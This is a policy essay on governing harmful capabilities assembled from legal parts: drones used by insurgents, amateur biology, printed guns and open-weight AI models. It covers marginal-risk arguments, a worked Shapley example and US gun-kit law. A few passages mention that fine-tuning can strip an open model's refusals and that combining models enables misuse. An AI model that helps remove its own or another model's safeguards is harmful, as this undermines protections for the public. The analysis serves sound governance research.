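# Controlling capabilities assembled from freely available components and open models

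## What an assembled capability is, and four examples of it

An assembled capability is an ability to cause harm that comes from combining components, none of which provides it alone. A component is any input, whether an object, a material, a design file, a model, a service or a skill. Such capabilities are hard to govern when most of their components are legal, useful and easy to get. Banning one component mainly affects people with ordinary reasons to want it, and a determined group may substitute something else. Regulators have met this problem in firearms, biology and the small drones that armed groups now fly, and it has arisen again with artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download.

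One example is the drone programme of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that the group first killed people with a bomb-carrying drone in October 2016, when one exploded while two Kurdish soldiers were examining it. By the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. The death toll stayed fairly low, at more than a dozen by military officials' estimate, but the commander of US special operations forces recalled a day when 70 drones were in the air and there were only small arms to fire at them.

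The aircraft were mostly consumer quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones that hobbyists use for filming. The group bought drones and related parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. It got much of the rest by conquest, including factories, manufacturing equipment, explosives and captured weapons. Explosives were an essential component and under tight legal control in most of the world, but the group got them by seizing the places that held them. Organisation also mattered. Iraqi forces in Mosul found standard forms for drone missions, with checklists for before and after the flight. By September 2017, after the group had lost Mosul, reported sightings of its drones had dropped to seven for the month, although shops still sold quadcopters. The drop is consistent with the view that territory and organisation were harder to replace than aircraft, but it doesn't show which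 loss mattered most, because several things had changed by then, including the other side's defences.

That difference in replaceability affects how well controls work. Complementary components serve the purpose only together. For example, a quadcopter with no munition can scout but cannot bomb. Substitutable components can replace one another, so removing one changes little. Rassler reports that the Islamic State's workshops used other materials when a preferred one ran short. A government can stop the capability altogether by cutting off a complementary component that has no substitute, but it only delays the group if a substitute is available.

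Dual use is a different idea from an assembled capability, though the two often occur together. It describes a single item with both a good use and a bad one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines dual-use science as research and technology with beneficial applications that people could also misuse to cause harm. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, applies the label similarly to AI models. Even a model released with safeguards qualifies if, for example, it could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The label is a sensible way to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, but it applies to one item at a time and doesn't cover what else the non-expert would need. It also leaves out components that hardly anyone would think of as dual-use, such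 as the battery in a hobby drone.

A controlled item sold in pieces is a different case. If a dealer posts a rifle in three parcels, the law already describes the finished item, and the buyer only has to reassemble it. Counting the parcels as a rifle solves the problem with little burden on anyone else. No such rule would work for a quadcopter, a phone and a bag of tools, because each has ordinary uses. Ghost-gun kits ended up in court because they fall near the line between these two cases.

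### The four cases

Of the four examples, drones have the longest record of actual attacks. Chávez and Swed's *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* places the turning point around 2013. Before then, mainly the more capable armed groups had drones. Afterwards, better commercial models made crude airpower available to insurgents, cartels and extremists of every sort. The components are the aircraft, a munition, a supply route and a pilot. Only the munition is strictly controlled nearly everywhere. Several governments also require the aircraft to have remote identification or geofencing, which is software that keeps a drone out of sensitive areas, as the Lowy Institute's *The ungoverned sky* describes, but users can disable both.

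Flying skill is the component that buyers cannot get off the shelf. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out 187 drone attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026, in a region where insurgents' drones cost a few hundred dollars each. In the first attack, in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two bombs and neither exploded. The spokesman for a separatist group in Mali says that Ukrainians gave its fighters a 30-day course in 2023. The group's drone unit made its first attacks about ten months later. (Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region.) Much of what a course like this teaches is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing or from other people and that written instructions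 do not fully convey.

Amateur biology is biology done outside universities and companies, in garages and shared community laboratories. Its components are second-hand equipment, reagents, published papers, public databases of gene sequences, DNA made to order, living samples and skill at the bench. Anyone with a modest budget can get most of these. Governments concentrate their rules on the samples. The United States, for example, restricts who may hold the pathogens and toxins on an official list, and European countries also regulate genetic modification as an activity. Many DNA makers also do synthesis screening, checking orders and customers before they make the DNA. The harm people fear is still hypothetical, since no publicly known outbreak traces back to an amateur laboratory, so biology is a poor case for counting attacks. It is useful for studying the role of skill, because much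 of the argument is about whether instructions are enough without skill at the bench.

The components of a printed gun are a design file, a consumer 3D printer, plastic, some metal parts and ammunition. The files circulate freely online, and the printer is an ordinary household purchase. In the United States, federal law mainly regulates the frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism and counts as a firearm in itself. A buyer can get most other parts without a background check. European Union law also controls barrels and several other essential parts. Printing is one way to make a ghost gun, which is a privately made firearm without a serial number. Ghost guns can also be built from kits or unfinished parts.

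With AI, the central component is a file of weights, the numerical parameters that make up most of a model like those that power chatbots. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Release means making a file or model available to the public, after which nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and paid connections, to models whose weights, code and data are all public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that downloadable weights mark the important boundary on that scale because, once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer update safety filters,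 cut off a user, watch for abuse or shut the service down.

People who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. A hospital might do this to improve the writing of medical notes, and someone else might do it to weaken the model's refusals. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only the other model's answers, so an open model can gain some of a closed model's ability even if the closed model's weights never leak.

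Model weights do no harm by themselves. Zhang profiles would-be attackers by what they bring to the model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Weights, the software to run them and many training datasets are free to download, but the hardware costs money. Zhang says government rules have so far mostly demanded transparency. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to disclose or document how they manage risk, but prescribe little about technical safeguards. Throughout 2026, people disagreed about whether governments should go further and restrict some releases outright.

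### Where a rule can act

Governments and companies can intervene at five points. The most familiar intervention is to control parts, by requiring a licence or serial number for an object or material, or by banning it. Legislators who control parts must decide how to treat nearly finished goods. One option is a ready-conversion test, which legally treats unfinished parts as the finished thing if someone can complete them quickly and easily.

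Controls on publication stop or delay the release of a design, a paper or a model. Their value depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what was already possible, so withholding a file protects no one if an equivalent is easy to find.

Purpose-based controls allow or ban a component depending on why someone has it. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons work this way through a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans materials according to the holder's purpose instead of by a list. The rule covers even substances that nobody had invented when diplomats drafted the treaties, but inspectors have to establish intent.

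Some components reach the user only through a machine or a service, which allows controls on orders. A DNA maker can refuse to produce a sequence, a company that hosts an AI model can refuse a request, and in principle a 3D printer could be designed to block gun parts. Controls on use, such as criminal penalties, no-fly zones and equipment that jams a drone's radio link, come last, at or near the harmful act. They disturb innocent users least but leave the least time to act, and they have other drawbacks. The Lowy Institute points out that bringing down a drone over a crowd can injure people, and that Australian law bars most uses of jammers.

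### What a working chokepoint needs

Controls on parts and on orders work best at a chokepoint, a step that most routes to a capability must pass through and that few suppliers or authorities control. The best-known argument of this kind in AI concerns computing power. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes Sastry and colleagues' argument that computing power suits regulation because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and has a very concentrated supply chain. Extending that reasoning to drones, DNA and gun parts gives five conditions.

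1. There are few suppliers. The Chinese company DJI has about 70 per cent of the consumer drone market, so its design choices reach most consumer drones, for better or worse: in November 2025 it announced that it would drop hard geofencing worldwide and rely on warnings.
2. Substitutes are poor. The Syrian armed group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham set up its own drone production and printed components, according to the Lowy Institute, which weakens any control that depends on shops.
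3. Someone can tell harmful use from ordinary use. In Vice's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones*, the trouble with the group's purchases is that "it just looked as if hobbyists were ordering drones".
4. Transactions are visible. Investigators used the serial numbers of drones they recovered in Iraq to work back to some of the shops that had sold them, as Rassler describes; a copied file leaves no such trail.
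5. An authority is able and willing to enforce the rule. AFP's *IS built up arsenal after 'red flags' ignored* (2020) covers an investigation which found that governments and suppliers had overlooked warning signs in the Islamic State's procurement.

Meeting one condition does little to make up for missing another. A regulator who sees every sale gains little if dangerous orders look like all the others, and a single dominant supplier is no help in a country where nobody can compel it. Open-weight AI already has trouble meeting the first condition, because one permissive developer is enough to supply everyone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* observes that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

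### Physical goods and files

Guns and drones are rival goods, meaning that one person's use of a particular object keeps others from using it. A drone that dives into a truck is destroyed, and the next attack needs another, which someone must buy and smuggle across the desert. Each purchase is a new chance to intervene, and each gun that police seize is one fewer in circulation. Model weights, however, can be copied by anyone at almost no cost, and deleting one copy does not affect the people who hold the others. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but not to a motivated person who can find a copy elsewhere. A late control on drone sales therefore still limits future supply, while a late control on a published model limits very little.

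Copying also reduces the number of people who need technical skill. Every workshop that builds armed drones needs people who know how. By contrast, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that one person who strips the safeguards from a model can pass the altered version to many users who could not have removed them themselves. Repairs spread less reliably, because a developer cannot make anyone install a safer version.

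Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, so they expect misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Chips are rival goods, unlike weights, which are free to copy, so lessons from physical supply chains apply better to chips. Kembery cautions that hardware may not remain a barrier, since smaller and more efficient models need less of it for the same ability.

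The other two cases, printed guns and synthesized pathogens, each combine information that can be copied with a physical thing that must be made. A gun file is as easy to copy as a set of model weights, but each gun still takes a printer, materials and hours of work. A gene sequence is also only information until someone makes the DNA, but once a pathogen exists, it multiplies by itself, unlike a gun or drone. A gun file also has essentially one use, while translators, programmers and doctors can use a general-purpose model as well as attackers can. A ban on publishing weights would therefore deprive the public of far more than a ban on publishing a gun design, even if the two bans worked equally well.

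## How much risk one more component adds

A component's marginal risk is the difference it makes to what an actor can already do. Let S be the set of components within the actor's reach, and let v(S) be the chance that the actor gains the capability from them. The marginal risk of one more component, c, is then:

v(S with c) − v(S)

The result depends on S as much as on c, so nobody can say how much risk a model adds without specifying what else is available. The added risk also depends on the actor, because a novice may learn a great deal from a manual that contains nothing new to a state laboratory.

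The chance of gaining a capability is only one part of risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A fuller estimate would also cover how likely the actor is to use the capability, how much damage would follow and how well defences would hold. By that estimate, marginal risk can be negative, because some releases help defenders more than attackers. The chance of gaining the capability is enough to show how components interact.

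### Marginal risk in the debate over open models

Engineers compared new systems with existing ones long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues cite a European transport regulation principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art.

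In the debate over open models, the idea goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They observed that researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, which sounds alarming until one learns that the same information is on the internet. They therefore proposed six steps for any claim that open models make some kind of misuse worse:

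1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies alone cannot show that open models increased the risk, although, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

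They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But open models added the ability to depict a specific person, and once somebody had shared a suitably fine-tuned model, people with no skill could use it.

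Both verdicts apply to the models of early 2024. The one on vulnerabilities also depends on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions need rechecking with each generation of models.

The concept spread quickly. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. OpenAI used the concept that August, when it released its first open-weight models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the models would change relative to existing technology, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. OpenAI compared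 its models with open ones from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with closed ones.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that such a comparison has a "moving target", and that OpenAI made it under its own rules with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

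### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A capability needs component A, component B and either C1 or C2. A and B are complements with no substitutes, while C1 and C2 are substitutes, like two brands of quadcopter. An actor with a full set has a 0.20 chance of gaining the capability, and an actor with anything less has a 0.02 chance.

If A comes out first, the chance stays at 0.02, so A adds nothing. If A comes out last, when B, C1 and C2 are already public, the chance rises from 0.02 to 0.20, so the same component adds 0.18. C1, by contrast, adds nothing if it comes out last, because C2 can already be used in its place. For the same reason, withdrawing C1 from the full collection changes nothing while C2 remains.

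The Shapley value, a method from game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging each component's contribution over every possible order. Four components can be released in 24 orders, and in each order exactly one release completes a working set and accounts for the whole 0.18. A completes the set in ten orders: the six in which it comes last, and the four in which it comes third, after B and one of the Cs. C1 completes it only in the two orders in which it comes third, after A and B and before C2. A's average is therefore 10/24 of 0.18, or 0.075, and C1's is 2/24 of 0.18, or 0.015.

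| Component | Adds if it comes out first | Adds if it comes out last | Orders in which it completes a set | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.18 | 10 of 24 | 0.075 |
| B | 0 | 0.18 | 10 of 24 | 0.075 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 24 | 0.015 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 24 | 0.015 |

The averages add up to 0.18, the full increase. They divide responsibility for a joint result on the assumption that all 24 orders are equally likely. A developer deciding about a particular release usually knows what is already public, and so should use the marginal figure for that situation.

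### What follows for developers and regulators

Every developer in this example can truthfully say that its own part makes little difference, even though the chance is now ten times what it was. Suppose the components are released in the order A, B, C1, C2. The developers of A, B and C2 can say that the chance didn't change when they published. C1's release did raise it, but its developer can say that withdrawing C1 now would not lower it. C1's developer is describing the effect of withdrawal today, while the others are describing the effect of release. If all four had to report the effect of release, C1's developer would have to report the full 0.18 increase.

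Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its "critical" threshold for cases where a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Neither C1 nor C2 could meet that threshold while the other was public, even though the capability requires one of them.

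The example also shows that controlling a part reduces the risk most when it has no substitute. Removing either A or B cuts the chance by 0.18, while removing C1 alone doesn't change it. Removing both C1 and C2 works as well as removing A, but a regulator then has to succeed with two suppliers. If one supplier controlled both, the pair would count as a single part without a substitute, and its average share would be 0.06, the same as A's or B's. With two independent suppliers, the shares of C1 and C2 total only 0.03. These figures leave out the burden of controlling each part, which could reverse the ranking. If A were a household battery and C1 and C2 were two brands of detonator, it would make more sense to control the detonators.

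A third consequence is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new release may add at most 0.01 to the chance, measured against whatever was public the day before. Eighteen releases can then raise it from 0.02 to 0.20 without anyone breaking the rule. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep". *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can always meet a per-step limit by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. The total also depends on the number of developers. If ten companies each add one per cent in a month, it rises by ten per cent. A limit on how fast the total rises would deal with both problems, but the post's author had not seen anyone propose one.

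The usual remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use, and recommends that they state their choice. With a fixed baseline, each of the eighteen releases would show the whole increase so far, and the last would show 0.18. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while careless ones carry on, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. These are reasons not to act on a fixed baseline alone, but they are weaker reasons not to report risk against one, since doing so takes a developer little effort and shows the accumulated increase.

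Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) uses both kinds of comparison. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives with what would be available in a world that had only the best models of 2023. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its own share is small compared with that of other developers. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. This makes a gradual rise in risk harder to hide, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

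### "It is already available"

People who defend a release often argue that something similar is already available, so releasing one more is harmless. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold:

1. The existing component really is equivalent.
2. The people who might misuse the new component know about the old one and can switch to it.
3. The old component will remain available.
4. The new component adds nothing in combination with others.
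5. The harm does not grow with the number of suppliers or users.
6. A developer need not answer for a release that adds no risk.

It is hard to establish that one model is equivalent to another. Williams and colleagues point out that companies have trouble measuring even their own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. To assess a competitor's model, a company may have only what the competitor chose to publish.

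A new component can also add risk by doing the same job as an existing one more cheaply, reliably or conveniently. In the invented example, suppose C2 is easier to use than C1, and a set with C2 gives a chance of 0.26. Publishing C2 after C1 then adds 0.06, although C1 already made the capability possible. The sexual images in Kapoor and colleagues' analysis followed this pattern. The Frontier Model Forum also counts a model as heightening marginal risk if it lets people with little skill do what previously required a well-resourced state.

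Some attackers are more likely than others to know about the old component and switch to it. Williams and colleagues say it is questionable to assume that attackers would do either. Someone who doesn't know which model is most dangerous may simply use the most famous one, and moving from a hosted model to one they must run themselves can take effort. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer, and only some of these can use the largest open models. The objection is strong for casual misuse but weak for an organised group, which has time to look for alternatives.

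It is safe to assume that the old component will remain available if it is a file that many people have copied, but not if it is a hosted model. Developers will often be tempted to compare a new open model with an existing hosted one, because open models usually trail the best closed ones. Suppose C1 in the worked example is a hosted service that its operator can still shut down. While C1 is the only version, shutting it down would lower the risk by 0.18. Once C2 is a public file, shutting down C1 would no longer lower the risk. C2 adds no risk on the day it comes out, but it removes the last practical way to reduce the risk later. However, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. Its value as a baseline depends on how well the operator controls it.

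*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides direct evidence against the premise about combinations. In its experiments, combining AI models enabled misuse that neither model enabled alone. Two models that look like substitutes on a benchmark may therefore be complementary for some purposes, and comparing the new model with the old one in isolation will miss this.

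The number of suppliers and users matters more for some harms than for others. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice, which harms more people as more people use models that give it, whatever other models exist. Another shop selling drones adds to the supply of drones, but an attacker who already has a copy of a public file gains nothing from another one. The premise is therefore most plausible for deliberate misuse of things that anyone can copy, which is also where people most often make the argument.

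Responsibility is separate from the amount of risk added. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gives a similar case with AI developers. Each has an 80 per cent chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever system comes first has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe. The first developer raises the chance of disaster by 72 percentage points, while a third raises it by only 2.88, from 86.4 to 89.28 per cent.

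These cases are good arguments for shared liability, which gives every supplier a reason to take care beforehand. But a developer may share the blame for a harm it could not have prevented alone, so the cases don't show that restraint by the last supplier would save anyone.

Defenders of openness reasonably reply that blocking a redundant component harms legitimate users and brings no benefit. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so most people who need one they can inspect or adapt must rely on someone else's release. Tse and colleagues list users who would lose out, including organisations whose sensitive data cannot leave their premises, speakers of languages that large companies neglect, and defenders who want to run security tools on their own machines. If C1 is permanently public, and C2 is no better,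 cheaper or easier to use and adds nothing when combined with other components, then withholding C2 deprives these users of it without reducing the chance of misuse.

That reply works when its conditions hold, but it applies only to one developer's choice. A government that can still act on both C1 and C2 before either is released is deciding about the combined figure, 0.18. Anthropic describes a similar collective action problem when it explains why its policy now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Even for a single developer, low marginal risk doesn't settle the decision, which also depends on the benefits of release. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework provides no way to weigh risks against benefits or to account for the downsides of not releasing a model.

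### Assessing the whole set

In principle, an assessor could estimate v for every set of components. Four components make only 16 sets, but thirty make more than a billion, and most of the estimates would be guesses. Researchers have looked for more manageable ways to account for everything else available.

One response is to keep testing after release. Jones and colleagues recommend this because any later model could change what an existing one makes possible. Tse and colleagues ask developers to retest affected components after a material change in training, tools, the ability to act as an agent, or the form of release. They also want periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold. They would match scrutiny to a model's position relative to the best closed models, with lighter checks for releases well below them. The periodic reviews would then have to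 catch a problem with this approach: as the best models improve, a level of ability that needed the strictest checks one year would qualify for light ones later, even if it had become no less dangerous.

A second approach is to model particular attacks and estimate how AI changes each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine scenarios. It separates the risk added by a higher chance of success from the risk added by greater damage. It also distinguishes "uplift" (the help an attacker gets from AI) in how effective attacks are, how many there are and which targets are chosen. This is more informative than a single figure, because an AI system that gives attackers no new knowledge may still let them attack far more often. The estimates are a first attempt and are more useful for ranking risks than as exact probabilities.

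*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) extends the method to biology and bases its thresholds for misuse on expected harm. It separates the harm expected without AI from the additional harm that AI enables, so harm enabled by earlier AI models is not counted as part of the baseline. The estimate also depends on how the developer releases the model, so the same model could fall below a threshold as a hosted service and above it as a public file.

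The worked example suggests a check that could supplement these methods and would take far fewer estimates than valuing every set. An assessor could start from everything now available and estimate how far the chance would fall without each component, and then without each pair. Thirty components would require 465 estimates. Removing single components would identify those with no substitute, like A, and removing pairs would identify components that substitute for each other, like C1 and C2. The check would still miss larger groups of substitutes. Consumer goods often come in dozens of interchangeable versions, so the assessor would do better to treat each such group as one component from the start.

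## When the law treats separate parts as the finished weapon

A government that already regulates a finished weapon can try to apply the same law to its parts instead of writing a new rule for each part. It can use a ready-conversion test, based on how little work remains to finish the weapon, or a purpose test, based on why the holder has the parts. American gun law relies mainly on ready conversion, while the treaties on chemical and biological weapons rely on purpose.

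### Gun kits and the 2022 rule

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, after the assassinations of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. Anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms must hold a federal licence, keep sales records and, in most cases, check the buyer's background. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on each gun so that police can trace it. These duties all depend on what counts as a "firearm". The definition, which the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) sets out, has four clauses:

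- (A) any weapon, including a starter gun, that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, has that as its designed function, or "may readily be converted" to do it;
- (B) the frame or receiver of any such weapon;
- (C) any silencer;
- (D) any destructive device, a category that includes bombs and grenades.

Clause A mentions conversion and clause B doesn't, and much of the later argument was about that difference.

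In 1968, few people could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. Companies now sell gun kits that buyers finish themselves. Some kits lack essential parts and need specialist equipment, while others contain everything and take about half an hour to finish. Some sellers argued that a kit was not a firearm, so they sold kits without licences, background checks, records or serial numbers.

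In April 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, issued a rule to cover these products. A kit counts as a firearm if it is designed to become a working gun or if someone could readily finish it into one. The same test applies to an unfinished frame or receiver. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), "readily" means in a way that is fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, but not necessarily the quickest or easiest way. ATF weighs eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of other parts, expense, scope (how much of the item has to change) and feasibility (whether the work might ruin it).

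The rule does not cover raw material, such as a block of metal, until it becomes "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon. When judging an item, ATF may also consider the templates, tools, instructions and marketing that the seller supplies with it. Before 2022, it looked only at the item itself.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Gun makers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect. A district court in Texas set it aside, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely agreed. The Fifth Circuit held that the Act never covers a kit or an unfinished frame, however close to complete. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two on 26 March 2025.

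Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion focuses mostly on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit before used common tools and publicly available videos to build a working gun from it in 21 minutes. To fall under clause A, the kit had to be a "weapon" that could fire, was designed to fire, or could readily be converted to fire.

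Gorsuch argued that "weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make, and that function usually defines such things. People often use artifact nouns for unfinished objects when the function is obvious. A novelist may ask a friend to read her "novel" when it is still a draft, and someone who has bought a flat-pack table from IKEA will call it a table before assembling it. Similarly, a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. The Act's wording supported this reading. It lists starter guns as weapons, although they normally fire only blanks, and it would not need to mention conversion if only working guns counted.

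The Court also used the starter gun to judge what counts as readily convertible. Its maker deliberately blocks the barrel, so clause A can cover it only because someone can readily convert it. In an earlier case, an appeals court had found that a person with no specialised knowledge could do so in less than an hour. The Polymer80 kit required no more time, skill or equipment, so clause A covered it too.

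The reasoning on frames was similar. "Frame" is also an artifact noun, and another section of the Act uses it for some unfinished items that need serial numbers. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the challengers conceded that they did not object to that earlier practice.

The holding is narrow. Because the challengers argued that the Act never reaches kits or unfinished frames, the Court needed only one covered example of each to reject the challenge. It did not decide where coverage ends. Gorsuch compared the problem to deciding when a heap of sand, losing one grain at a time, stops being a heap. He also left open how much weight ATF may give to tools and instructions. The government conceded that clause A does not let it regulate triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines on their own.

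### The objections

Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent relies heavily on the difference between clauses A and B. Congress mentioned conversion or assembly for weapons, silencers and destructive devices, but not for frames. Thomas argued that an object someone must convert into a frame isn't a frame yet. ATF had taken the same view in a 2021 court filing. Thomas added that a kit without a finished frame isn't a weapon either, and that Congress uses words more precisely in laws than people do when they talk about furniture.

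This is a serious argument about frames, but it is less persuasive about kits, because clause A does mention conversion and a starter gun is no more ready for combat than a kit. Thomas replied that starter guns usually have working frames and that Congress listed them as an exception to the ordinary meaning of "weapon".

Another objection is that the idea could reach too far. Owners can convert the AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, into a machine gun. If an object already counts as whatever someone could turn it into, millions of owners could be "felons-in-waiting", as the appeals judge Andrew Oldham put it. Gorsuch answered that a different statute with different wording governs machine guns, and that the government disclaimed any such reading. Neither point limits the idea of ready conversion itself, so a legislature that wants to use the test elsewhere would have to write its own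 limit.

Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented separately, agreed that the rule fits the Act for the two Polymer80 products but doubted whether a few valid examples should be enough to uphold a whole rule. Thomas illustrated the same point with a law that covers motorcycles. A regulation extending that law to every motor vehicle would be wrong, he argued, even though some motor vehicles are motorcycles.

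Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but acknowledged that the line "is not entirely clear", so a business acting in good faith might not know which side a product falls on. For most of the Act's duties, prosecutors must prove that a seller knew the conduct was unlawful, but for background checks they need to prove only that the seller knew the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less worried, because a maker in doubt can submit the product to ATF for classification.

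### Laws on combinations of parts

Congress has sometimes regulated parts more directly. A 1938 statute, which the Gun Control Act replaced, covered "any part or parts" of a firearm. The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires the registration of machine guns, short-barrelled rifles, silencers and some other weapons, and it now uses the phrase "combination of parts" in defining several of them. Its definition of a machine gun includes any set of parts from which someone could assemble one, if a single person has or controls all the parts.

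The machine-gun definition comes closer than the 2022 rule to regulating an assembled capability. It applies to the whole set of parts, whether they came from one shop or several, and nobody has to judge how quickly they could be assembled. But enforcement depends on finding the parts in one person's possession. The approach also works best for sets with few innocent uses, as a case about a short-barrelled rifle showed.

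In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), a manufacturer sold a pistol with a conversion kit. The kit's shoulder stock and long barrel turned the pistol into an ordinary rifle, but the stock and the pistol's own short barrel made a short-barrelled rifle, which the National Firearms Act taxed at the time. The government said the company owed the tax on making such a rifle because it sold all the parts together, but the company won. Three justices found the statute ambiguous because the parts could make either kind of rifle, and they applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. Justice Antonin Scalia reached the same result because the statute mentions combinations of parts for machine guns and silencers but not for rifles. Justice Thomas would have decided *VanDerStok* the same way.

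The two cases are consistent. The Polymer80 kit made only a pistol, while the Thompson/Center set had an obvious lawful use. So it matters whether parts have another plausible use, even when purpose isn't formally part of the test.

OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas invalidated key components of the older statute, the National Firearms Act, in more than a dozen states, lifting restrictions on buying silencers and certain other weapons. CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) cites sources saying that President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to appeal what appears to be the same ruling. Defining parts broadly makes little difference where the duties attached to the finished item no longer apply.

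### The 2022 rule under challenge again

By May 2026 ATF had not changed its definitions. Its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* explains that the agency was still reviewing its more technically difficult rules and would put any proposal out for public comment. ATF did propose to relax one requirement introduced by the 2022 rule. Dealers would have to keep sales records for 20 or 30 years instead of indefinitely, according to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*.

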